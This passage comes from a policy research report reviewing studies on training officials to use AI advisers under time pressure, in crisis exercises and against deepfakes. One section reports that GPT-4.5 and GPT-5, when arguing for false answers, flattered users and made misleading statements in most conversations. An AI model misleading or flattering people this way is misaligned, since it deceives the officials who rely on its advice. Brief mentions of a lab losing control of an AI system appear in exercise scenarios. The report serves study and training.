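Bahner and colleagues studied very few people, and other research is less encouraging. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since 18% of the students who had practised with failures still missed the fault. Reducing the share of people who miss a fault from 80% to 18% would be very useful to a department, if a larger trial confirmed the result.

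Jones and colleagues ran the closest test of this method with a language model. People who received feedback and saw an always-wrong adviser fail four times became more resistant, but people can learn only distrust from an adviser that is never right. The adviser that was right half of the time is a better model for a course. In the first experiment, people who had encountered it distinguished more between true and false arguments, judging by how far their confidence moved, than people who had encountered the always-wrong adviser. This difference was significant but several other results were not, so it is only a hint that practice should mix good and bad advice.

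An instructor also needs to know what careful users do differently. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted errors in a model's answers to resemble hallucinations, outdated information and the effects of malicious instructions. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people used the model to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Those who resisted the errors tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently once they had verified an answer. Those who were misled often copied whole paragraphs, kept going back to the model's answer, or hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. The study did not train anyone, and the careful users may have been more able. But the hesitation is encouraging, because a course could teach people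 to stop and check when they hesitate.

### Teaching the regions where a tool is weak

Trainees who see a tool's failures one at a time have to work out for themselves what the failures have in common, and many get it wrong. In an early experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, participants wrote descriptions of the types of case in which an AI was weak. Only half described them accurately, and those people later performed significantly better than the rest.

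Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore gave trainees the descriptions. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect people's unaided answers to a set of cases, the tool's answers to the same cases, and a record of when people choose to rely on the tool.
2. Use an algorithm to find groups of similar cases, or regions, in which people would do better if they relied on the tool more, or less.
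3. Have a language model describe each region in plain words, then refine the description with examples that it wrongly includes or leaves out.
4. Teach people the resulting rules before they start using the tool.

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.2% when people used an AI to look for traffic lights in unclear images, but had no effect when they used a language model to answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

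Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the method had failed with the language model. They proposed two measures of whether a region is worth teaching:

- Coverage = the tool's errors in the region ÷ all of its errors
- Error ratio = wrong answers in the region ÷ right answers in the region

A region with high coverage contains many of the tool's mistakes. In a region with a high error ratio, users have good reason to expect a mistake. Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 as their cut-off, or one wrong answer in three. They found that such regions existed, but that the algorithm of Mozannar and colleagues described them poorly. Showing a language model all the mistakes and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

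Stringham and colleagues also questioned how the earlier study had measured success. An adviser may know that a tool is bad at pension law without knowing any pension law, so the final answer can be wrong even though the lesson worked. They instead asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, to say for each question whether they would use the AI. After lessons on its strengths and weaknesses, 18 of the 20 made better choices, and the average improvement was large. However, there was no control group and the same questions appeared in both rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

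The lessons also did some harm. The share of correct choices rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People apparently applied rules to questions that the rules did not fit. Lessons therefore need examples of when a rule does not apply, as well as when it does.

### A boundary rule for a briefing tool

Suppose a department tests a briefing tool on 200 requests to which it already knows the correct answers. The tool cannot search the web, and its training data ends in March.

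| Type of request | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise documents the user supplies | 96 | 4 | 10% | 0.04 |
| Describe events after March | 16 | 24 | 60% | 1.50 |
| Everything else | 48 | 12 | 30% | 0.25 |

Questions about events after March make up only a fifth of requests but produce 60% of the errors, so they are worth a rule: "Use the tool to summarise documents you give it. Do not rely on it for anything after March unless you give it a document that covers the point."

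Trainees would then practise on requests close to the boundary. The tool can reliably handle "Summarise the attached February inspection report", but not "What has the inspectorate found since then?" "Summarise the report and say whether its recommendations are now in force" combines the two kinds of request, so the trainee should split it and look up the second part elsewhere. For each request, the trainee would predict whether the tool will be right, see its answer and then learn the correct one.

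An official who applied the rule perfectly and accepted everything else would accept 144 of the 160 right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. The two-sentence rule would therefore give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. Because the official would still accept 16 wrong answers, there is reason to keep checking important claims, including those in summaries. The rule would also not help with obstacles the tool failed to mention, unless the department had counted omissions as errors when it tested the tool.

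### What happens when the model changes

None of these experiments taught people about one version of a model and then tested them on its successor, but there is evidence that failure patterns can change from one model to the next. Stringham and colleagues compared models on the same 4,900 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had five regions above the cut-off, which together contained 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2%. Better models may be harder to teach about, because fewer of their mistakes fall into patterns that a person could remember.

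The warning signs in how a model responds also change from one model to the next. Jones and colleagues switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 used flattery in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-4.5 sometimes backed down when questioned, but GPT-5 never did, and GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. The participants also differed, which may explain part of the change. Still, an official who had learned to distrust flattery and to press the tool until it backed down would have found both habits much less useful with GPT-5.

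The briefing rule could become harmful after an update. If the supplier added web search and the tool then answered 36 of the 40 questions about recent events correctly, the error ratio would fall from 1.50 to 0.11. An official who still followed the old rule would reject nine right answers for every wrong one. The rule had helped officials tell right answers from wrong ones, but it would now cause algorithm aversion.

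Officials who know the reason for a rule should adapt better when the tool changes than those who have only memorised the rule. If they know that the tool's training data ends in March, they can work out what a later cutoff or a search function would change. They can't work this out from a rule based only on observed results, such as "weak on housing statistics". Habits that apply to any model, such as opening the source behind an important figure, will probably stay useful longest.

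After each update, the department can rerun its 200 requests to find out which rules still hold, and it then has to tell its staff what has changed. An email may not be enough, because most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned about failures missed the first one. Staff may also need a short practice session with the new version's mistakes.

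## Experiments on using AI advice under time limits

Chivvis and Kavanagh expected hands-on practice to make leaders familiar enough with an AI tool to use it when time is short. Testing this requires knowing how time pressure affects people's use of advice, and whether familiarity with the tool changes that effect. Researchers have studied time pressure fairly often but have hardly looked at familiarity.

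### What haste does to reliance

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The average weight they gave the AI's advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

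The true rise may be smaller, because the researchers used a version of the measure that ignores direction, so a pathologist who moved away from the AI's figure also scored above zero. Some of the movement over two weeks was probably ordinary inconsistency, which a countdown could easily increase. But the AI's figure also had more influence under the countdown in a regression that accounted for direction (0.48, up from 0.41), so at least part of the rise is probably real.

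Errors were no more frequent with the countdown than without it. The researchers counted cases in which a pathologist first put a sample on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing, and then followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases that difference could be chance.

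Relying more on the AI may have been sensible. Under the countdown, the pathologists' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. The study was too small to confirm that the AI reduced the effect of the countdown. A related analysis by the same team, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports that the pathologists were almost equally confident with and without the countdown.

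In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 American adults pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a facial recognition system that was right 92% of the time, and answered again. Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look.

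This could happen without haste making them gullible, because their first answers were worse after a short look and they therefore disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. On the trials where the system was wrong, seeing its verdict lowered accuracy by 44% after the shortest look and 31% after the longest. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

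Other results conflict. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of an automated adviser's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. *Split-Second Decisions* reports that military cadets and officers playing drone operators followed more wrong recommendations when they had AI advice, but that time pressure did not increase this effect. In their own study of 36 Belgian cadets and officers, Salatino and colleagues found that participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice, and when they had 4 seconds rather than 15.

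Time pressure seems to make people rely on a tool more, at least in some tasks, but the evidence that they accept more of its mistakes is mixed. Like the aircraft game, these experiments gave people only seconds to decide, whereas a minister in a hurry may have an hour to make this decision and several others. Rosbach and colleagues point out that even pathologists usually hurry because of the number of cases, not because of a countdown.

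### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, ran an early test of whether the order of judgement and advice matters more when people are rushed. In their main experiment, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once, and others had to give their own answer before seeing it. Half of the participants worked with timers on the screen.

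| | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timers | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| Advice first, timers | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no timers | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, timers | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

Without timers, it made little difference whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but gave the AI's poor answers much more often. Accuracy was about the same either way, and people with timers and no AI scored only 0.51. Showing the advice first is therefore reasonable when speed matters and mistakes do little harm, but if following bad advice would be harmful, it is worth the extra seconds to have people make their own judgement first.

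More time can also make people accept more advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people answered first and then saw an AI's suggestion. Those given more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the suggestion. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and extra time helped them move away from wrong predictions.

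Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that people in a hurry stick with whichever answer they had first, which would explain both results. The first answer was the AI's in one experiment and their own in the other. If that is right, extra time gives people a chance to revise, which may make them rely on the tool more or less.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians from six American health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display collected the important findings as they came in. In the rest, the display also gave recommendations at the end, and three-quarters of these were correct.

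The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as with no support. The information display alone brought no clear improvement, but it was not clearly worse than the version with recommendations. It is also hard to attribute the improvement to the recommendations themselves, because in a third of decisions the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, and accuracy was not detectably lower when the recommendation was wrong.

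The clinicians who did see a recommendation rarely changed their minds. When their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, they switched in only 15 of 66 cases (a RAIR of about 0.23). When their first answer was right and the recommendation was wrong, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases (an RSR of about 0.94). Making an early judgement protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice, so a crisis team that commits to a judgement too soon may benefit little from its AI tool.

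### A policy task with ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran the experiment most like policy work, reported in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 American adults to act as city council members. A company that had contaminated the town's water offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and explain why in an essay. They had seven documents, including a government brochure, a campaign pamphlet and a leaked estimate of the clean-up cost. Some were biased and one was irrelevant.

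Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot with access to all the documents during the first third of that time, during the last third, throughout, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for faults such as invented facts.

| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
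|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People with 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, while people with 30 minutes did best if they began on their own. This reversal is statistically significant, but most of the individual comparisons are not. With 10 minutes, early access was clearly better than late access but not clearly better than no chatbot. With 30 minutes, none of the differences in essay score was significant.

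Given extra time, people who started alone found about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who started with the chatbot found almost no more. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout could recall the main point of only 2.0 of the seven documents, compared with 3.0 for people without it. Weaker recall could matter to a minister who has to defend a decision in parliament the next day. However, people who used the chatbot after 20 minutes of independent work wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it.

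Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore shows how useful an accurate tool is to people under time pressure, but not whether they would have caught its mistakes. Early access might look much worse if the tool failed to recognize that one document was irrelevant or misread the leaked costs.

Padmakumar and colleagues found that software developers offloaded more work to AI when they had less time. The researchers also tested how well the developers understood what they had built. Those who offloaded more generally understood it less. A few offloaded a lot and still understood their code well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar task.

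### Taking longer when more is at stake

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether people slow down and check more carefully when a decision matters. In the study, 52 people diagnosed a made-up disease in creatures built from blocks, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Half read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The others read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus unless they were very accurate.

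The high-stakes group took longer to decide, but was no more accurate overall and made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, slower decisions were associated with greater resistance to wrong advice. Johnson concludes that in the high-stakes group, longer thought was associated with more deference to wrong advice, but the published estimates imply almost no relationship there.

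The experiment is small. Both groups rated the task as equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different, and people may also have taken longer over harder cases. Even so, the result is a reason not to tell officials only to "take more time" over important decisions, because those who spend that time rereading the tool's answer may persuade themselves that it is right.

### Three meanings of familiarity

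Familiarity with a tool can mean at least three things, and each could speed up a decision in a different way.

Fluency with the interface means knowing how to load documents, word a request and find the source behind a sentence. It saves time, which an adviser can use to check the AI's advice or to finish early. The consultants who received an overview of prompting finished soonest and were wrong most often, so the saved time does not necessarily go into checking.

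People who know where a tool tends to make errors save time because they know what to check. In the earlier example of a briefing tool with training data ending in March, an adviser with time to check 40 of the 200 answers would find 24 errors by checking the answers about later events, but only about 8 by choosing answers at random. This is the best argument that familiarity lets people use AI quickly and well, but it holds only while the adviser's knowledge of the tool is up to date.

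Habit means doing something without deciding to. It is the fastest of the three, but also the most dangerous if the habit is to accept the answer. A tool that is usually right rewards people for not checking, and the students accepted a wrong answer from an adviser that had been right every time before. But people in the habit of opening the source behind the main figure would still check it under a deadline, because they would start without having to think about it.

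Swaroop and colleagues found signs that haste can become a habit. In their first experiment, 159 people did the alien puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. After a timed block, people kept much the same pace and way of working when they had no timer. Timed drills could likewise teach officials to rush when they don't need to.

### An experiment on familiarity and time

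None of the experiments described here varied both how much practice people had with a tool and how long they had to decide, and such experiments seem to be rare. Zhi and colleagues asked participants how often they used language models, but used the answers only to adjust their results. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years in the job relied less on the AI, but those years reflect experience with pathology rather than with the tool. Hua and colleagues say that researchers still need to test people who have experience with automated systems.

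A two-by-two experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would randomly assign policy advisers to practise with a tool or to spend the same time on the same subject without it. The practice would include planted errors and feedback on the correct answers. Each adviser would then be randomly given short or ample time for test cases that mix right and wrong advice. Researchers could set the time limits as Zhi and colleagues did. They first timed people without a limit, which took about 20 minutes, and then chose 10 minutes as short and 30 as ample.

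The important result would be whether practice reduces the harm done by the time limit. The table gives invented results for the unpractised group and two possible results for the practised group. Each cell shows the share of right advice followed, the share of wrong advice followed and the sensitivity (d′).

| | Ample time | Short time | Fall in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 70%, 40% (0.78) | 75%, 60% (0.42) | 0.36 |
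| Practice, if people use what they know about errors | 80%, 30% (1.37) | 80%, 35% (1.23) | 0.14 |
| Practice, if habit takes over | 80%, 30% (1.37) | 90%, 80% (0.44) | 0.93 |

In both cases, practice appears to work very well when people have plenty of time. But if habit takes over, almost all of the benefit disappears under a deadline, when Chivvis and Kavanagh expected it to matter most. Testing people only with ample time could not show which case applies.

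If individual d′ scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the experiment would need roughly 200 advisers to detect the second pattern and about 1,300 to detect the first, where practice protects people only a little. Testing each adviser under both time conditions would reduce these numbers, but the carry-over that Swaroop and colleagues found would confound the results unless the untimed cases came first.

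A third group could practise for just as long with a tool that never made a mistake. They would gain fluency and perhaps a habit of accepting the tool's advice, but would learn nothing about errors. If they performed as well under a deadline as the advisers who had practised with seeded errors, fluency would be enough and departments would not need to seed errors in training.

### Designing timed drills

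Until someone runs that experiment, departments have to design drills from indirect evidence. Officials should probably begin a drill by writing down their own judgement, and roughly how confident they are in it, before they see the tool's recommendation. The results from the alien puzzles suggest that this makes people less likely to follow bad advice and takes little extra time. The results from emergency clinicians show the risk that people will then defend a first answer they formed too early. Instructors should therefore include cases where the tool is right and the obvious first answer is wrong.

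The council experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since people with only 10 minutes did worst when they got the chatbot late. But much of the help they needed from it was with reading. An official short of time could ask the tool for a summary of the documents, then write down a provisional decision before asking for its recommendation. Nobody in these experiments tried that order, so it would be worth testing.

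The next part is a short checklist that never changes, because people under pressure are unlikely to invent good checks. Mastrianni and colleagues note that emergency medicine already uses something similar, the diagnostic time-out, in which doctors pause to question their diagnosis, and that it costs time they may not have. For a policy adviser, four questions might be enough:

- Did the tool change my mind, and if so, what evidence did it give?
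- Which claim would change the decision if it were false, and does its source support it?
- Is this a kind of request that the tool often gets wrong?
- What could the answer have left out?

Officials cannot slow down for every decision, so they also need a rule for when to do it. Low confidence is a useful trigger. When the facial recognition system was wrong, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer in 33% of trials, compared with 6.7% for people who had said "definitely". A workable rule would be to stop and get one piece of evidence from outside the tool whenever the official was unsure, the tool changed their mind and the decision is hard to reverse. The outside evidence matters because Johnson's participants took longer without becoming more accurate. An official could call the department's lawyer, for example, rather than ask the same chatbot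 whether it is certain.

The rule would miss people who are confidently wrong when the tool agrees with them, so the checklist still has to apply to every important decision.

Instructors should start without a time limit, so that officials learn the checks before they have to do them quickly. They should then shorten the time allowed, and finish with some untimed cases to see whether anyone is still rushing. Throughout, they should record each official's speed together with the shares of right and wrong advice the official follows, because someone who gets faster while following more of both has learned to accept advice without checking it.

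Ministers can practise with their own advisers. The adviser brings a one-page brief, and the minister has ten minutes. The minister says which way they are leaning before hearing what the tool recommends, then asks what the adviser thought before using the tool and which claim the adviser checked. At the end, the minister explains the decision without looking at the brief. Doing so would quickly reveal whether nobody had thought the decision through.

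## Crisis exercises and the adversary's AI

A timed drill trains one official, or a minister and an adviser, but in a real crisis a dozen officials have to agree on a response, and another government then reacts to it. Governments often rehearse this with tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials and talk through a simulated crisis as it unfolds. These exercises are also the obvious place to teach officials how an adversary might use AI, which Chivvis and Kavanagh wanted training to cover.

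The organisers write a scenario, assign roles and hand out a briefing. The participants discuss the situation and agree on a response, usually against a deadline. The organisers then announce what happened next, which may depend on the response or follow a fixed script, and the group discusses again. After a few turns, everyone joins a debrief.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a fairly typical exercise held in Washington. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, said governments had "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

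Exercises are good at exposing gaps like this. If nobody in the room knows who may order a department to stop using a tool, that becomes clear within minutes, without any need for statistics. An exercise can also expose poor reasoning, such as a group settling on one explanation for a rival's move and never considering another. Repeating the scenario with different groups helps to separate a real gap from the quirks of one group. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants formed a mock committee of the US National Security Council.

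It is much harder to learn whether an exercise improves participants' later decisions. Organisers rarely have a comparison group, so they can't tell what the same officials would have done without the exercise. Enthusiastic feedback measures only participants' reactions, the lowest of Kirkpatrick's four levels. Fifteen officials who deliberate together also produce only one decision to analyse, so a trial that judged those decisions would need many groups.

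### Three exercises with senior officials

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who were much closer in rank to ministers than the cadets, doctors and students in most of the experiments. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

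In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download and run, so the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

The same problems dominated all three sessions. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also depended on FlowGPT's developer for information about the product's risks, and acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product.

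Some of these findings follow from the scenario. Officials found the state's relationship with the developer awkward, as expected when the scenario's writers had made the state a sponsor. The time lost over the crisis threshold is more informative because it reflects what participants did, and it suggests a remedy that a government could adopt before a crisis. Participants' other priorities included independent technical capacity to evaluate AI and specific advice, rather than broad warnings, for the organisations most at risk.

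The published findings cover what officials discussed and which preparations they thought important, but include no test of what anyone learned. The organisers could have tested this by asking participants to handle a different AI crisis before and after the session, or by checking six months later whether their governments had agreed on a threshold.

Officials in the exercises also discussed a crisis caused by an AI model, but did not practise using one to make decisions. A minister could leave understanding open-weight models well and still accept an invented figure in a brief. One lesson does apply to AI decision tools, which is to ask who tested a model and what the tests left out.

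### A human council and an AI council

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game that George Mason University in Virginia ran in December 2023. Two versions of a US National Security Council committee faced the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Nine people, many of them former senior officials, formed one committee. GPT-4 played all nine members of the other, knowing only their job titles, and also gave that committee's group recommendations. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

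The game had three turns of about 40 minutes. It began with an American destroyer, the USS Barry, drifting without power while Chinese vessels harassed it.

| Situation | Human committee | GPT-4 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese vessels surround the destroyer | Reach the ship, using lethal force if necessary | Use force only in defence and seek high-level talks |
| China threatens trade routes and jams communications | Prepare to escort merchant ships and disrupt the jamming with a cyber operation | Strengthen cyber defences, apply limited sanctions and increase diplomatic pressure |
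| China imposes an embargo and moves troops near two small Taiwanese islands | Impose massive sanctions, defend Taiwan's main island but not the two small ones | Condemn China, limit the economic damage and prepare for a rapid military response |
| China team's last move | Backs down | Invades the two islands and keeps up the blockade |

The exercise does not establish that the humans' toughness worked and the AI's caution failed. The China team did say that it found the human committee more willing to fight, but the team consisted of Americans, who may have reacted as Americans would. It was also not fully separated from the human committee's meetings, so it may have overheard how determined the members were. Each committee played only once. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these problems and the lack of robust controls. Real Chinese leaders might have answered the same threats with force.

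Comparing the two committees' ideas is more useful for training. GPT-4 suggested evacuation and humanitarian plans, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The human members said in the debrief that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI had suggested them. They also drew on knowledge that GPT-4 did not use. Some remembered how the US Navy had escorted tankers during the 1980s, and the committee judged that the two small islands could not be defended.

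In the first turn, GPT-4 also ranked the goals of only four of the nine members and gave none of the individual recommendations the organisers had requested. The organisers chose not to ask again, to keep the game realistic. In a real office it would be sensible to ask again, but someone would first have to notice the gap. GPT-4 was also slow to change its priorities, and still ranked the safety of American personnel first after the destroyer was under way again, while the humans had moved on to access to Taiwan and a peaceful end to the crisis.

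In the game, people played against an AI, but governments want to know whether people do better with an AI's help. Jaffer and Jones suggest a later game between two human committees, only one of which has an AI assistant. For training, an organiser could let a committee agree on a plan, then show it the AI tool's list of suggestions and record which ones it adopts. The list should contain some good ideas the committee is likely to have missed and at least one that an experienced member should recognise as unworkable.

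### Deception with AI-made evidence

Training on how an opponent might use AI covers three cases. The opponent can use AI to deceive, let it make or shape decisions, or corrupt the tools that one's own officials use. Officials need different skills for each case.

Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop considered a scenario in which a fake video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Leaders in Washington might doubt the video and still face public demands for a tougher response. Proof that it was fake might come too late to calm the public. An exercise based on this scenario should continue after the team establishes that the video is fake, with legislators and journalists still demanding action.

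Experiments support this concern. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that a warning made viewers rate a deepfake video as more likely to be fake and less reliable. Yet *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* found that such videos can still influence people who have been warned. An official who recognizes a deepfake may still think differently about the person in it.

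People's unaided ability to spot fakes varies greatly, so teaching officials to do it by eye may not be enough. *Is this real?* reviews studies of deepfake videos in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers could not reliably tell real videos from fake ones, and their accuracy fell to 23% on the harder fakes of familiar people. This is a concern for officials because an adversary would probably fake someone they know. People also can't rely on how sure they feel. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) identified 79% of real videos and 72% of fakes, but were equally confident about both.

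Training can help people tell fake images from real ones. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 American adults to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, then showed everyone ten fake images and five real ones. The table includes four of the lessons. The values in the last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the average rates, where a hit is a fake image called fake and a false alarm is a real image called fake. A lower bias score means participants were more ready to call an image fake.

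| Lesson | Fakes identified | Real images called fake | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | +0.35 |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | +0.23 |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | +0.09 |
| Ten images with right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | +0.38 |
| How AI generates images | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | +0.31 |

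Only the two lessons with tips, written or illustrated, produced a statistically significant rise in the share of fakes identified. Feedback alone had no detectable effect, which somewhat weakens the case for ground-truth feedback. Ten verdicts may be too few for people to work out what the fakes have in common, so an instructor should explain what gave each one away. Knowing how the technology works did not clearly help either, so a lecture on image generators may be a poor use of officials' time.

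After two weeks, no group did significantly better than the people who had received no lesson. The group given illustrated tips still led by about five percentage points, but only 764 people remained in the analysis, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

### Do deepfake drills make people doubt the truth?

A course that shows officials many convincing fakes could lead them to dismiss a genuine video of troops crossing a border. An adversary would gain from that too, because it could call true evidence fake and expect people to believe the claim.

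Geissler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tips for spotting fakes made people worse at recognising real images. They conclude that their own lessons avoided this, but their evidence is too weak to show it. The illustrated tips lowered accuracy on real images by about four points. The 98% confidence interval runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine, so the experiment cannot rule out a substantial loss.

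The bias scores also suggest that greater suspicion could account for much of the 13-point gain. If the illustrated tips had only made people readier to call images fake, without improving their ability to tell fake images from real ones, the share of fakes identified would still have risen from 61% to about 71%. However, that ability seems to have improved as well.

The balance of real and fake images matters even more in practice. Two-thirds of the test images were fake, a far higher share than a ministry would normally receive. If 50 of every 1,000 images were fake and officials performed at the average rates in the table, they would catch six or seven more fakes per 1,000 images after the illustrated tips, but they would also doubt about 38 more genuine images.

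Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on real images in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, in which they trained 524 people to recognise fake faces. Each person saw fakes from one of five image generators. Some received a general lesson covering all five, and others received a shorter lesson on the errors of the generator whose fakes they would see. Both lessons included practice questions with explanations.

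With GPT-5's images, the general lesson had much the same effect as Course A. People identified more fakes but doubted more real faces, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.7%. The lesson on GPT-5's errors raised accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9%, with no significant loss on real faces. With the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, while the specific lesson raised it from 89.4% to 97.4%.

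Five months later, 342 of the participants returned, and none of the groups had become significantly less accurate. This is encouraging after the fading that Geissler and colleagues saw, but the two studies are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the original improvement may have come from practice with the test. The main follow-up also reused the images from the post-training test, although results on new images were similar.

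These results are the best reply to the objection because they suggest that vague training, rather than deepfake training as such, causes distrust of real evidence. The reply is weaker in practice because participants who had the specific lesson saw only fakes from the generator they had studied, and an adversary will not disclose which generator it used. The lesson also goes out of date when the generator improves.

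Officials should therefore spend most of their training time on verification. Geissler and colleagues point out that checks such as reverse image search are too slow for ordinary people to apply to everything they see online, but a crisis team has only a few images that matter and a staff to check them. To check the video of the arrest, the team can call the president's office, ask its own representatives in Taipei and find out who first published the footage, none of which depends on how good the fake is.

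An exercise can make officials practise this by including both true and false evidence. In one turn, a team might receive three items: the false video of the arrest, a genuine but blurred video of ships leaving port, and a genuine recording that the adversary calls a deepfake. For each item, the team decides whom to ask, what it would do if the item were true, and whether it can do anything useful before it knows. The organisers count both accepted fakes and rejected genuine items as errors. If every suspicious item turned out to be fake, the exercise would teach officials to reject anything suspicious, much as the short tutorial on chatbots made people resist a charity's appeal as well as a dubious one.

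### An opponent whose moves may come from a machine

In another part of the Carnegie workshop, the experts received intelligence that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and taken the human out of the process. They found China's intentions very hard to read because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move. A government might openly remove the human in this way to convince a rival that it could no longer back down.

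Chivvis and Kavanagh expect officials to treat an aggressive move by such a system as deliberate, although it might be a malfunction. They draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that people see other governments' actions as more coordinated and intentional than they are. Overconfidence in AI could strengthen that tendency.

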